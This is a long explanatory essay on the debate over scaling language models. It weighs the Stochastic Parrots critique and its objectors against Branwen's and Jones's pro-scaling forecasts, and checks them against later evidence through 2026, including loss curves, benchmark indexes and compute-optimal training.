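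Branwen's example of Janelle and the ice cream makes almost the same point, since getting a pronoun right barely changes the average error either. Branwen concluded that a model whose average error kept falling would eventually have to fix such mistakes, while Bender concluded that researchers should test for them directly. Both can be right, but Bender's advice is useful whether or not Branwen's forecast comes true.

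### Research that did not happen

The group said the main risk to the field was "misdirected research effort". Work on getting large models to beat benchmarks took time away from methods that try to capture meaning, and from building technology with datasets small enough to curate carefully, which would also suit more languages. Over 90 percent of the world's languages, spoken by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology.

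To show how far the field's attention had shifted, the paper reports that about 26 percent of sampled papers from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. That is evidence of BERT's popularity, but not that those researchers would otherwise have worked on something better or that the alternatives would have succeeded. The paper does name one promising project, Masakhane, in which researchers work with speakers of African languages on machine translation without needing terabytes of text.

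The group considered whether abandoning the race for size would deprive deaf people of better automatic captions, since larger language models had helped improve speech recognition. It argued that the largest models were typically too slow for live speech anyway, and that there might be other ways to improve recognition. But it allowed that large models might turn out to be critical. In that case, it said, developers should keep them for this purpose and limit the harm they could do elsewhere, perhaps by watermarking their text so that people could detect it.

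In the interview, Bender raised the broader worry that if everyone rushes towards a goal only a few companies can reach, the field loses whatever the others might have tried.

### What the group recommended

Most of the recommendations concern what a team should do before it trains anything.

- Work out the financial and environmental costs at the start, and report the computing time and energy used.
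- Include documentation in the budget for a dataset, and collect only as much text as the team can document thoroughly within that budget.
- Hold a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. The team should consider alternatives to the plan as well.
- Identify the people whom the system will affect, including those who will never use it, and find out what matters to them.
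- Spend less effort on leaderboards and more on finding out how models do a task, and look for methods that are not "endlessly data hungry".

Only the advice on documentation effectively limits size. Its purpose is accountability, because if nobody knows what is in the training text, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or answer for it. The group did not promise that curated data would raise scores.

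The limit could be tight. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are roughly 210 billion words, which would take a person about 1,600 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. People can document a dataset without reading all of it, but they need to know where the text came from, who wrote it and what the filters removed. Jones had in mind 10 trillion tokens, more than thirty times as many as GPT-3's, so here his plan does conflict with the group's advice.

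None of the recommendations is a ban. When Lukas Biewald interviewed Bender on *Gradient Dissent*, he asked whether research on ever-larger models should stop. She did not say it should, but she wanted developers to test their models as other engineers test parts, to establish what a model can do, under which conditions, and how it fails. She also credited OpenAI with thinking seriously about GPT-3's possible downsides.

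### Distilled and compressed models

By 2021 researchers had several ways to make a language model smaller. They could train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), store each parameter less precisely to save memory (quantization), or use the same parameters in several layers. BERT has 340 million parameters. DistilBERT, made by distillation, has 66 million, and ALBERT, which shares parameters between layers, has 223 million.

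Bender and colleagues accepted that compressed models performed as well as the original BERT and sometimes better, but they did not think this solved the problem. The compressed models still relied on large quantities of data, and storing and shrinking the original model took a lot of storage and processing.

That is a fair description of distillation, because somebody has to train the large model first. It fits ALBERT less well, because ALBERT's layers share parameters from the start, without anyone first training a larger model.

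Branwen had treated the same dependence as a reason to build the large model first. The ethics group took it to mean that small models did not free the field from large ones. The group's own remark about running costs partly supports Branwen. If millions of people use a small model every day, the savings may well repay the cost of training the large model it came from. But they would not necessarily help a university or a language community that could not afford to train the large model.

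### Three readings of the argument

The later forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that people have used the phrase "stochastic parrots" for several separate arguments. The part about size can itself be read in at least three ways, which lead to very different predictions.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reports that transformers had kept benefiting from size, so it does not support the claim that larger models will stop doing better on tests. It does doubt that those results show progress in language understanding, calling it "far from clear" that beating benchmarks with large models brings the field any nearer to that goal. Gebru went further in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describing a race to build larger and larger models "for no reason", although the paper gives the better performance of larger models as a reason for the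 race.

The paper raises the possibility that larger models will work better, but not by enough to justify their risks. It asks researchers to weigh the benefits against the risks but does not do so itself. Critics complained that it left out the benefits. Bender replied in the Tech Brew interview that most work on language models already dwelt on the benefits, so the group had set out to collect the risks in one place. She added that a language model is not a specific application. Whether its benefits outweigh its risks depends on what people use it for, so nobody can settle the question for language models in general. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that nobody can cite the paper as proof that the risks of large models outweigh their benefits. The paper supports the more modest claim that developers were rushing to build larger models without having checked whether the benefits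 justified the risks.

The text best supports the reading that the field is neglecting other research directions. The abstract recommends encouraging directions "beyond ever larger language models", the section on benchmarks describes the work displaced by the race for larger models, and the conclusion repeats the point. This reading also fits Bender's interview with MIT Technology Review, in which she called the upsides of large models obvious and asked how to get them while reducing the risk. The argument's weakness is that neglecting other work is a mistake only if that work would have succeeded, and in 2021 the group could offer little evidence that it would.

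Bender and her co-authors did not claim that size had stopped helping, which would have directly contradicted Branwen, and their paper does not discuss the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Branwen and Jones mostly asked whether a rich company could afford a billion-dollar model and what it would get for the money, while Bender and her co-authors mostly asked what burdens such models would place on everyone else.

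The two sides conflict mainly over where research effort should go. If Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is right, larger networks will learn by themselves most of what researchers pursuing other approaches are trying to build in by hand, and much of that work will be wasted. Under the weak version, new algorithms are still needed, which fits the ethics group's complaint about neglected research.

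### Goldberg's objection: size is the wrong target

On 23 January 2021 the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published a short response, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg 2021). He endorsed most of the paper's content and thought the final version much better than an early draft he had read. But he argued that the question in the paper's title was the wrong one, and that none of its criticisms was really about the size of models.

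Goldberg argued that a model's energy use depends on how much computation it needs, and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to that. Google's mixture-of-experts model Switch-C, for example, has far more parameters than GPT-3 but is more efficient, while a model that shares parameters between layers can look small and still take a great deal of computation. He also argued that a small model trained on bad data will be just as racist or sexist as a large one, and just as hard to interpret. He feared that people would conclude that small models were safe.

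According to Goldberg, Gebru replied on social media that the group counted the size of the training data as part of model size, and that the paper says so. The paper does say this in its first sentence.

Goldberg thought this was an odd use of the word and argued that it didn't justify the title anyway. The paper shows that a large dataset is not automatically diverse or good, but not that it is worse than a small one of the same quality. Collecting a lot of good text might be hard, but Goldberg saw that as a challenge for researchers, not a reason to prefer less text.

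He was mostly right, but he overstated his case, because the paper names at least one danger that does grow with the number of parameters. Very large models fit their training text so closely that an attacker can extract personal information from them, and the researchers who demonstrated this found larger models more vulnerable. Another example is retraining. Social movements change language, and the group thought large models cost too much for even big companies to retrain them often enough to keep up. The documentation argument also depends on size, since more text takes more work to document, although a company with enough money could do that work.

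A commenter on Goldberg's piece made a similar point about interpretation. A linear model is usually easy to understand, but one with a billion parameters would be extremely hard to interpret. If a 100-parameter model could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out how it did so.

Another reader used the argument about diversity to criticize small datasets. The German Credit Dataset, which researchers often use to study fairness, has only 1,000 entries. About 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany, so a random sample of 1,000 people there would on average include fewer than one. The same reader warned that people who select texts by hand bring their own prejudices to the choice, as social scientists often have. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes curation will make a model fair, but it matters less to the argument for documentation, because a written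 record would at least let others see what the curators had chosen.

Goldberg also accused the group of presenting a political view about what a language model should reproduce as if it were beyond debate. This dispute has little to do with model size, and several readers thought he had misread the paper.

His distinction between parameters and computation matters for judging the later evidence. The success of a model with few parameters doesn't by itself support the ethics group, because its builders may have trained it on far more text, and used more energy, than a larger model needed.

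### Google's objection: the missing work on efficiency

Jeff Dean set out Google's position in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". He also objected that the authors had given Google's reviewers one day's notice instead of the two weeks the company required.

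Gebru described the process very differently in an email to colleagues, which Platformer also printed. She wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing began, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. A manager then ordered her to retract it without explaining what was wrong. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that her own manager eventually read her a confidential list of flaws aloud, because he was not allowed to send it. By Gebru's account, the listed flaws included treating the paper's subjects "casually" and painting too bleak a picture. The list also included a claim that Google had designed all its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems described, but no requests for specific changes. Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise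 the paper, but received no answer to her points.

Bender answered the charge about missing research in the Gradient Dissent interview, saying that nobody had ever told the authors which work they should have cited, and that they had cited some research on reducing these problems. She had told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that she was very open to adding references. The magazine had seen the draft and confirmed that it mentioned several efforts to make language models smaller and cheaper. The draft argued that these efforts had not been enough.

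The published version also mentions such work, including distillation, a workshop on efficient language processing and tools for measuring energy use. But it doesn't estimate how much energy any of this had saved or might save. Dean therefore had a point, because a reader could finish the paper knowing Strubell's figures but not whether they still applied. Google researchers later published their own paper on training efficiency, as VentureBeat's *Google-led paper pushes back against claims of AI inefficiency* reports.

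Many AI researchers found complaints about citations a strange reason to order a retraction, Simonite recounts, because authors normally address them by revising the paper. The conference's reviewers also accepted the paper. Dean repeated his objection so often that some colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone.

Even with better numbers, efficiency would address only part of the argument. If engineers halved the energy needed to train a given model, a company could use less energy, or it could use the same amount to train a model that needs twice the computation. The 300,000-fold growth in compute suggests that developers had mostly been choosing larger models. Cheaper training would let more groups build a model of GPT-3's quality, but they might still fall behind if the leading companies kept building bigger ones. Efficiency also would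 not address the loss of research time that could have gone to other methods.

### Claims that evidence can test

The paper makes few predictions, but Bender made some in the Gradient Dissent interview, calling them guesses and partly hopes. She thought language models would remain useful, but that developers would learn not to put them at the centre of applications where someone has to be accountable for the words. In those applications, the models would return to supporting jobs, such as choosing between possible outputs. If people took bias seriously, they would also prefer methods that learn more from smaller datasets, which a team can document and keep up to date. She expected running models on phones to push developers in the same direction, because an enormous model does not fit on a phone.

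The table compares these guesses with the claims of the pro-scaling essays. It measures both by what models can and cannot do, because both sides appealed to this, although test results cannot settle whether a machine truly understands language.

| Claim | Side | Do the sides conflict? | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling smoothly as compute grows | Essays | No. The ethics group questioned what the gains were worth | Much larger training runs land near the old curve | The curve flattens early |
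| Larger models learn reasoning and common sense from text | Essays | Yes | Models solve new problems that contain no accidental cues | Scores collapse when testers remove the cues |
| Language models will move to supporting jobs where someone must answer for the words | Ethics group | Yes | Companies use them mainly to rank or check outputs | Companies send the models' own text straight to users |
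| Developers will come to prefer smaller datasets | Ethics group | Yes | Leading models train on less text than GPT-3 | Leading models train on far more |
| Good small models need large ones first | Essays | Partly. The ethics group saw this dependence in compressed models but wanted other routes | The best small models learn from the outputs of larger ones | A small model matches a large one without any such help |
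| A given level of performance quickly gets cheaper | Essays | No. Total spending can rise at the same time | The price of reaching a fixed score falls year after year | The price stalls |
| The race for size keeps raising total costs and energy use | Ethics group | No. The essays expected bigger budgets too | The largest models take more money and energy each year | Efficiency improves faster than models grow |
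| High costs leave the best models to a few rich companies | Ethics group | No. Jones also expected large companies to build them | The same few companies stay in front | Universities or small firms train equally good models |

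## Did larger training runs keep producing better models?

DeepMind, which Branwen had counted among the doubters, was one of the first companies to build a model larger than GPT-3. In December 2021 Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues presented its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, in *Scaling Language Models*. They trained Gopher and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and tested them on 152 tasks.

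Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had scores to compare. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it got 60 percent of the questions right. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and random guessing would get 25 percent. The gains from size were largest in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising abusive language, and much smaller in logic and mathematics.

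Gopher's lead over GPT-3 is weak evidence about the effect of scale. By the six-operations rule, training Gopher took about 5 × 10^23 operations, only 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, and the 2020 formula predicts that this increase would lower the loss by just 2 percent. Much of Gopher's 16-point lead on MMLU is probably due to other differences, such as better training text. Comparing Gopher with its smaller versions is a fairer test, because all six models were trained on the same number of tokens from the same collection. In that comparison, mathematics and logic lagged behind other subjects.

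In 2021 the weakness in mathematics seemed to support nostalgebraist, who expected larger models to become more reliable without becoming much better at reasoning. The weakness did not last. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve 92 percent of the school word problems in a test called GSM8K, although OpenAI had included some of the test's practice problems in the training data. By 2026 language models were having their most striking successes in mathematics.

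### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tests, larger models did worse. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a superstition or popular myth, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful.

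Training on next-token prediction should produce this result. The web contains many confident statements that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model that predicts the web better will repeat them more faithfully. The loss can therefore keep falling, as Branwen expected, while the model's answers get worse.

In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues offered prizes for more tasks on which larger models do worse, and they reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries and gave 11 of them a third prize, but judged none good enough for a first or second. In one winning task, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", because they had memorized the saying better. In another, called hindsight neglect, the model is given a bet and its result and must say whether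 the person was right to take it. The right answer depends on the odds, but larger models were more likely to answer according to whether the person had won.

Most of these failures were temporary. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four of the tasks. On six, it fell at first and then rose again. They suggested that many of the tasks contain both the intended task and an easier one that leads to wrong answers. On this account, a small model can do neither and guesses, a medium-sized one does the easier task, and a large one can do what the prompt asks. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on hindsight neglect too.

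Scale helped less on TruthfulQA. OpenAI found that before training on human feedback, GPT-4 was only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that most of the improvement came after that training. The ethics group was therefore right that predicting human text better is not the same as giving better answers, although developers found a way to improve the answers without making the models smaller.

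### A forecast made before the run

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most direct test of the claim that loss falls predictably. OpenAI trained a series of small models, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants, with *b* negative. The constant *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because some of the text is simply unpredictable. The 2020 formula had no such term. Shortly after the large run began, the team used the curve to predict its final loss, without looking at any partial results. The prediction was very accurate.

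OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would be more than 60 times GPT-3's compute and more than 20 times the level at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their curves to break down. So the returns from larger training runs did not stop where the commenter on Jones's essay had feared, although by then DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments had changed how developers divided compute between model size and training text.

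The test was also limited because OpenAI chose the data, used its own training method throughout and published the forecast after it had succeeded. Predicting a model's loss also isn't enough to predict which abilities it will have. OpenAI managed to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute, but gave hindsight neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

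Users could notice the improvement without looking at a loss curve. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, almost twice GPT-3's score, which left later models little room to improve on the test. Understanding AI reports 88.7 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and puts the practical ceiling at about 93 percent because some 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Judged by MMLU alone, progress would have seemed to have nearly stopped.

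### The wall of 2024 and 2025

Late in 2024, several people close to the leading companies concluded that larger training runs were no longer bringing the improvements they once had. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, before it learns from human ratings or from problems with checkable answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied on social media that progress had hit a wall.

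OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not do brilliantly on benchmarks. It was priced at 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 15 times as much for output. Many reviewers liked its writing but could not see what justified the price. OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

GPT-4.5 looked worse than it was because customers were comparing it with o1, which OpenAI had already released. GPT-4.5 was a bigger model, while o1 had been improved by training it to reason at length before answering. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 126, the first GPT-4o 128 and GPT-4.5 137. But o1 scores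 142.

GPT-4.5 improved on its own predecessors roughly as much as one should expect. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on the day of its release that each half-step in the version number stood for roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then be a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI gives a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback 105 points, so the step to GPT-4 brought about 21 points and the half-step to GPT-4.5 about 11, as they would if each tenfold increase in compute brought the same gain. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch's margin of error for the early model alone runs from 80 to 112, but the scores show no sign that progress had stalled.

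If each gain of 10 or 11 points requires ten times as much compute as the last, a company has good reason to look for other ways to gain points, as OpenAI did with o1 and its successors.

### The loss curves of late 2026

For three years outsiders had to argue about pretraining without seeing the losses. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted AI companies to use such figures to set common safety limits on development. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling-law study and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

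OpenAI measured its models' loss (log-perplexity) on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. GPT-3.5's perplexity was therefore 2.7, equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step, and the unreleased model's was 2.1.

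*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

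Progress along the slow early line was also uneven. Most of the drop in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved over the next three years. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was close to GPT-4. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model, which reached a lower loss of 0.876. People who saw a plateau in 2024 were therefore describing a real pattern in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4.5 is evidence against their explanation that larger training runs had stopped working. Most of the other models from those years did not test that explanation.

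Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's new loss curve as confirmation of what he had said the year before, that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. He also wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, which leaves a serious gap. The chart shows that pretraining got better in 2026, but not whether larger runs were the reason, since better methods or better text could also lower the loss.

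### Why the new losses do not fit on the old curve

These figures are for OpenAI's code, so they can't be compared directly with Branwen's, which were for ordinary web text. The 2020 formula gave GPT-3 a loss of 1.73, and Branwen guessed that people would score 0.86. Program code is far more predictable than web text, since brackets have to close and the same names keep coming back, so a model can have a loss of 0.9 on code and a much higher one on news articles. Nobody has published a human score on OpenAI's code, so these figures don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has passed human level.

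Loss per token also depends on the size of the tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary can cover the same file in fewer tokens, but each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows.

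Even percentage changes are hard to compare, because nobody knows how much of the loss on this code is unavoidable. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is a reduction of 16 percent. But if a perfect predictor would still have a loss of 0.6, then GPT-4 was 0.31 above the minimum and Astra only 0.161, so OpenAI had removed almost half of the avoidable error. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point by 杨's account, saying that a tiny reduction near the minimum might bring a large gain in intelligence. Branwen had earlier made the same argument about the last fraction of a bit.

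Anthropic's losses are much lower, but they come from a different dataset. Losses are therefore comparable only within one company, and the gap does not show that Anthropic's models predict text better. The table takes Anthropic's losses, and the scores on its in-house version of the ECI, from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, which read them off Anthropic's charts. The index slightly favours the Claude models because Anthropic tested them with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones.

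| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
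| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Whether Anthropic's pretraining also sped up in 2026 is less clear. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as turning sharply downward, but the losses it gives only partly support this. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250, or about 0.025 a year. By Fable 5.2 it had fallen to 0.237. 机器之心 dates that model to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, which makes the rate since Mythos Preview about 0.022 a year. Only the unreleased model makes the decline in 2026 look much faster. Techkoll reports that METR also found the change less distinct than OpenAI's, and suggested that Anthropic's loss had simply kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

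### Lower loss and greater ability

The models with the lowest losses in the table are also the most capable, as the pro-scaling essays predicted, but the relation is loose. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same loss. Kaplan used examples like these to argue against a safety limit based on loss alone, since such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

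Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much reasoning models that anyone can download improved without a fall in loss. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the record score for all such models. The uncertainty range is wide, at 35 to 75 percent, and the leading companies' models may behave differently. Still, the estimate means that changes in loss reflect only part of the models' progress.

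Capability scores have clearly risen. On the ECI, Gopher scores 104, GPT-4 126, GPT-5 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 154. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Epoch AI, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Not every measure shows this acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four, and one of them, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, rose in a straight line throughout. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short comments begun in 2024, separated the ECI record by company and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Some readers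 of the charts had therefore been wrong to assume that the industry as a whole had sped up twice.

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index began to rise faster at that point. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis in an informal note on 5 December, according to Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer to reason, check their work and try again. Benchmarks reward this skill, which can improve even when the loss doesn't fall. OpenAI may have gained mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, with the two together producing a fairly steady rise.

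Mathematics is a better guide than benchmark indexes to what the best models can do once they pass the hardest questions people have written for them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by one of its models. The conjecture, one of the main open problems of theoretical computer science, implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as a whole class of problems believed to be intractable. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December an unreleased Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample (*Has an artificial intelligence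 solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras).

These results are strong evidence against the prediction that larger language models would be impressive but banal. They are weaker evidence for scale alone, because the models were also trained extensively after the next-token stage. Pachocki nevertheless linked such abilities to specific levels of loss, which 杨 lists: fluent conversation at about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, major advances in hacking and higher mathematics below 0.8, and solutions to long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but could not say what they would be.

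Pachocki drew up that list after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had admitted as much in 2020. The essays were right that the loss would fall and that new abilities would follow, but after six years of data there is still no way to predict which abilities those will be.

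### How Branwen's forecasts did

Branwen made a second set of forecasts at the end of May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. They covered the next two years, and Branwen later added verdicts to some of them in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The table shows how the main forecasts from both essays turned out.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling predictably beyond GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-4 landed on a curve fitted to far smaller runs | Right |
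| Models with trillions of parameters prove possible and useful | 2020 | Kimi K2, a strong Chinese model, has a trillion but uses about 32 billion for each token | Partly right |
| WinoGrande and similar tests fall by 10 trillion parameters | 2020 | GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande, up from GPT-3's 77.7; people score about 94 | Nearly right |
| The price of a second GPT-3 halves every 16 months | 2020 | In September 2022 the company MosaicML offered GPT-3's quality for under $500,000 | Too cautious |
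| Few organisations change course, and no arms race follows | 2020 | Google, DeepMind and Facebook had all built rivals by 2022 | Wrong |
| Large companies are too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access | 2022 | They rushed out chatbots after ChatGPT | Wrong |
| Computers learn to generate video | 2022 | OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 | Right |
| Self-driving cars make no major progress | 2022 | Waymo was giving over 100,000 paid driverless rides a week by late 2024 | Wrong |
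| The largest vision models stop being fooled by doctored images | 2022 | Researchers largely dropped the question | Not shown |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a breakthrough | 2022 | DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | Right |
| Chinese AI is probably overrated | 2022 | Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the ECI in November 2025, when the best model had 154 | Doubtful |

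Branwen said the most important forecast to go wrong was the one about large companies. In 2022 Branwen had expected Google and its rivals to keep their models behind the scenes, improving search results, while start-ups built the striking products. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity panicked the large companies. Branwen compared this to the Soviet launch of Sputnik and did not feel bad about the mistake, arguing that such moments are impossible to predict and that even OpenAI had not seen it coming. That is a fair defence for missing the date, but Branwen had now underestimated twice how quickly companies would act on the evidence, the first time while writing about that very evidence. Jones understood the companies better. He had expected GPT-3 to set off far larger projects elsewhere, although he was wrong to think it would take only months.

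Some of the verdicts Branwen added are generous. In 2022 Branwen doubted that mixture-of-experts models were the right approach, and later counted this as correct because newer designs use many small parts and hardly resemble the old ones. But DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models of its time, still selects a few parts for each token, so the doubt looks more wrong than right. Branwen was stricter about Gato, a DeepMind model that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Google ended that line of work to concentrate on competing with ChatGPT, and Branwen marked as unknown whether a larger version would have shown surprising new abilities.

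Branwen was also right to doubt that the largest training runs would keep doubling their compute every 3.4 months. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would have used more than a million times GPT-3's compute. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or less than about 320 times GPT-3's compute.

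## Were the models of 2020 and 2021 too large for their training data?

The largest language models roughly tripled in size in the year and a half after GPT-3, but their training text hardly grew. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion. Both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that spending the same compute on smaller models and more text would have worked better.

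The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares training a language model to taking a picture through a telescope. A wider opening or a longer exposure gathers more light. Similarly, a network can pick up finer patterns in language if it is bigger or trains for longer on more text. In practice, the choice between them depends on which is cheaper.

### Two rules for dividing the compute

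In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of training text grows only to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The researchers wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In their experiments, large networks learned more from each token than small ones did. Reaching a given loss took the least compute when they trained a very large network and stopped early, while its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

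Taken literally, their formula would have made GPT-3 even larger. For GPT-3's compute budget, it gives 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how one counts the compute, and only 150 to 180 billion training tokens.

Two laws in the Kaplan team's paper also contradicted each other beyond around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, the limit that Jones suspected was a misunderstanding. One law gave the lowest loss a model can reach with a limited amount of text. If text grows as slowly as the team advised, that minimum falls roughly as compute to the power −0.03. The other law had the loss falling faster, as compute to the power −0.05, so the predicted loss would eventually drop below the minimum. The team speculated that a model might have learned everything predictable in language by the point where the two laws cross. A simpler explanation is that they were adding too little text. If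 text grew as the square root of compute, the minimum would fall as compute to the power of about −0.048, and the two laws would barely conflict.

DeepMind found that the best model size grows roughly with the square root of compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

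- They recorded the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, and noted the size of the model that reached it.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text. The loss was high for very small networks, which lacked capacity, and for very large ones, which saw too little text. The best size lay in between, and the team tracked how it moved as the budget grew.
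- They fitted a formula to all the final losses:

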